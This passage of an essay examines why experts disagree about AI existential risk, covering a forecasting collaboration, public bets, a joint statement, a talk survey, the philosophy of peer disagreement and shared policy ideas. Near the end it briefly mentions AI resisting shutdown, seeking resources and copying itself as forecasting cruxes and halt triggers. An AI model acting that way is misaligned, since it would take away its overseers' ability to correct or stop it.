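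This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would see a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable if the peers examine the evidence independently. If they are all waiting for one another, perhaps none of them will change their minds even when the evidence is good.

### How far to trust the result

Twenty-two people cannot represent everyone who disagrees about AI, and the institute chose them partly because their views were far apart and they were good at discussion. They also spent only about ten minutes per question on most of the cruxes. The results for Blake and Yael don't apply to every pair, since the METR question would make no difference for many of the 121 possible pairs.

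Open Philanthropy, which has funded much work on AI risk, paid for the project. Its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group and suggested the reading that the sceptics did beforehand. The sceptics also had three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, one of them from Open Philanthropy. This arrangement probably favoured the concerned group, if anyone, which makes the sceptics' lack of movement more striking. However, another funder might have chosen different people to represent each side.

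The project also took place in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research. The participants might give different answers now that METR has found faster progress inside Anthropic.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert the participants either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Several said they had learned when each theory holds. The AI project achieved something similar by showing that the two groups agreed about what AI would be able to do this century but disagreed about how quickly it would gain power and how it would use that power.

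### Bets, joint statements and public events

A bet is a simpler way to make people commit to a prediction. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. The rules make Kurzweil's prediction more precise by specifying that three judges will each question the computer and three people, spending two hours on each interview.

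Bets can also expose mistakes quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on at least five of six such exams by 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the first one in March, and Caplan published the result.

Betting on the end of the world is harder, because nobody could collect the winnings. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in 2017 by agreeing that Caplan would pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed money at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 per cent above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 above about 35 per cent. But the sum was so small that either man might have accepted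 bad odds for the publicity.

In 2025, two groups with opposite expectations of AI met and tried to write down what they agreed on. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views and hard to understand one while committed to the other.

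Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists 11 points of agreement. It followed a two-day workshop in July 2025, where three of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, and that if companies build such AI within a decade, it will not be normal. In the meantime, they think AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

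They still disagreed about claims 3 and 4. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow process of learning from the real world will hold it back. Because both sides predict similar things for the next few years, those years may do little to show who is right. The authors said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

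People who agree can also be wrong. The statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025, predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently. By 2026 AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Whether that counts as independent scientific discovery is debatable, but the prediction already looks much less likely to hold.

A statement with many signatures raises a different problem, since it has to be vague enough for everyone to sign. More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a 2026 warning about the economic effects of AI. One person who refused gave his reasons in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. Here too, the disagreement was about speed. He accepted that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution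 did, but he objected to the claim that this could happen over a "vastly shorter time frame".

Public events change more people's views, at least among those new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, and took questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

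| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Two of the ten experts changed their answers, but ten people are too few to show that experts react differently.

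Kestin and Soares interpret people's increased confidence as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, Soares helped to write the study, and nobody tested how the same audience would respond to an equally persuasive sceptic. The study does show that newcomers can change their minds in an hour. The informed sceptics in the institute's project, who had already heard the main arguments, barely changed theirs in eight weeks.

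### Should equally informed opponents move towards each other?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people cannot knowingly disagree if they started with the same probabilities. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that each must also know the other's current estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on, and know that the other is rational. The institute's participants knew a great deal about each other's views but ended up with medians that differed by a factor of more than 150, so at least one of these conditions did not hold.

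The most obvious possible explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups started from different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when people spread across the continents and large mammals died out. The sceptics also put much less trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. Aumann's theorem does not show which starting point is better.

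Philosophers disagree about what ordinary people should do when someone equally reliable disagrees with them. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any more reason to suspect the other's arithmetic than their own. More generally, he thinks people should give an equally reliable opponent's judgement substantial weight, and Adam Elga thinks they should give it as much weight as their own.

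Peter van Inwagen describes a harder case, his disagreement about free will with David Lewis, a philosopher he admired who knew all the same arguments. Van Inwagen kept his view and suspected that he had some insight he could not put into words. Lewis could have said the same about his own view, which weakens this answer.

The restaurant example is convincing because the friends can compare their past success at arithmetic without assuming that either answer is right. Nobody can compare past success in this way for forecasts that run to 2100. Elga accepts that in disputes like the one over abortion, people often disagree about so many related questions that they have no neutral way to judge each other equally reliable. The dispute about AI is similar, since the two groups also disagreed about which evidence and experts to trust.

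People who want to compromise between two forecasts still have to choose how to average them. The plain average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which the institute used to combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the METR question, gives 1.7 per cent.

It is more useful for each side to ask how likely the other is to be thinking about the problem correctly. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is 0.12 per cent, the concerned group's is 20 per cent, and the sceptic thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the concerned group is right. The sceptic should then raise their estimate to about 1.1 per cent (0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 20), roughly nine times the original figure. A concerned person who gives the sceptics the same chance of being right should lower their estimate only from 20 to 19 per cent.

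Very low probabilities are therefore more sensitive to self-doubt. A sceptic still need not give every alarming prediction a 5 per cent chance, since anyone could then raise the estimate by making a more extreme claim. The weight given to an opponent's view should depend on evidence of their reliability, such as the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. The superforecasters' poorer results on AI in the tournament are a reason for the sceptics to raise their estimates a little, though only a weak one for a question about 2100.

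People who do not change their minds may still have a reason to hold back. Suppose five companies each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). This is the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. It is a good reason to agree on a rule before anyone acts alone.

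### Rules of conduct

It helps to answer a claim before explaining why someone makes it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations addressing each person's specific beliefs with evidence produced large and lasting reductions in those beliefs. Psychologists had long assumed that evidence could hardly change conspiracy beliefs, because they meet emotional needs. The experiments were not about AI forecasts, but they show that a belief can meet an emotional need and still respond to facts. The podcast study by Truong and colleagues traced most disagreement about AI risk to questions of cause and effect, which also suggests that there is usually a claim to answer.

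When an explanation of someone's motives does seem necessary, it should be applied to both sides. In the institute's project, the concerned group cared most about what AI safety researchers thought, and the sceptics cared most about what superforecasters thought. A sceptic might say that believers follow their friends, but anyone who discounts one group's view for this reason should discount the other's as well.

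Participants should record their predictions and their reasons for any change. The institute could separate the effect of the news from the effect of the debate only because participants wrote down why they revised their forecasts. Questions also need precise wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI would show instrumental convergence, by seeking resources and resisting being switched off, but a question about published examples of this behaviour was useless as a crux, partly because participants could not tell who would decide what counted.

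Organisations should protect people who dissent. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group only about a quarter as often if one other person answered correctly. One open dissenter at an AI company may make it easier for colleagues to say what they think. Kapoor and colleagues want stronger protection for whistleblowers, even though they disagree about how fast AI will develop. The same protection should cover an employee who thinks the company is exaggerating what its models can do, because voicing that opinion before a share sale could also be costly.

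Finally, the two sides can look for policies they both accept without first agreeing on the forecast. One participant in the institute's project thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that AI kills 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. This goes too far for expensive measures but is about right for cheap ones. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk would save an expected 160 million lives at the concerned group's final estimate, and nearly a million at the sceptics' estimate.

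The joint statement identifies several such measures: requiring AI companies to disclose their safety precautions and admit independent auditors, having governments employ people who can follow the technology, and keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons. It also states that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should therefore watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will happen. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), proposes two broader aims: that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers have security arrangements stable enough to make that possible.

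Agreement is harder to reach on measures with greater drawbacks. A company that publishes its safety tests loses little if superintelligence never arrives, but a long halt to AI research could delay new medicines for years. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent may accept that delay, while someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent may not. They could still agree now on what would trigger a halt, such as evaluators finding that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and wait to decide until there is evidence that the danger is real.
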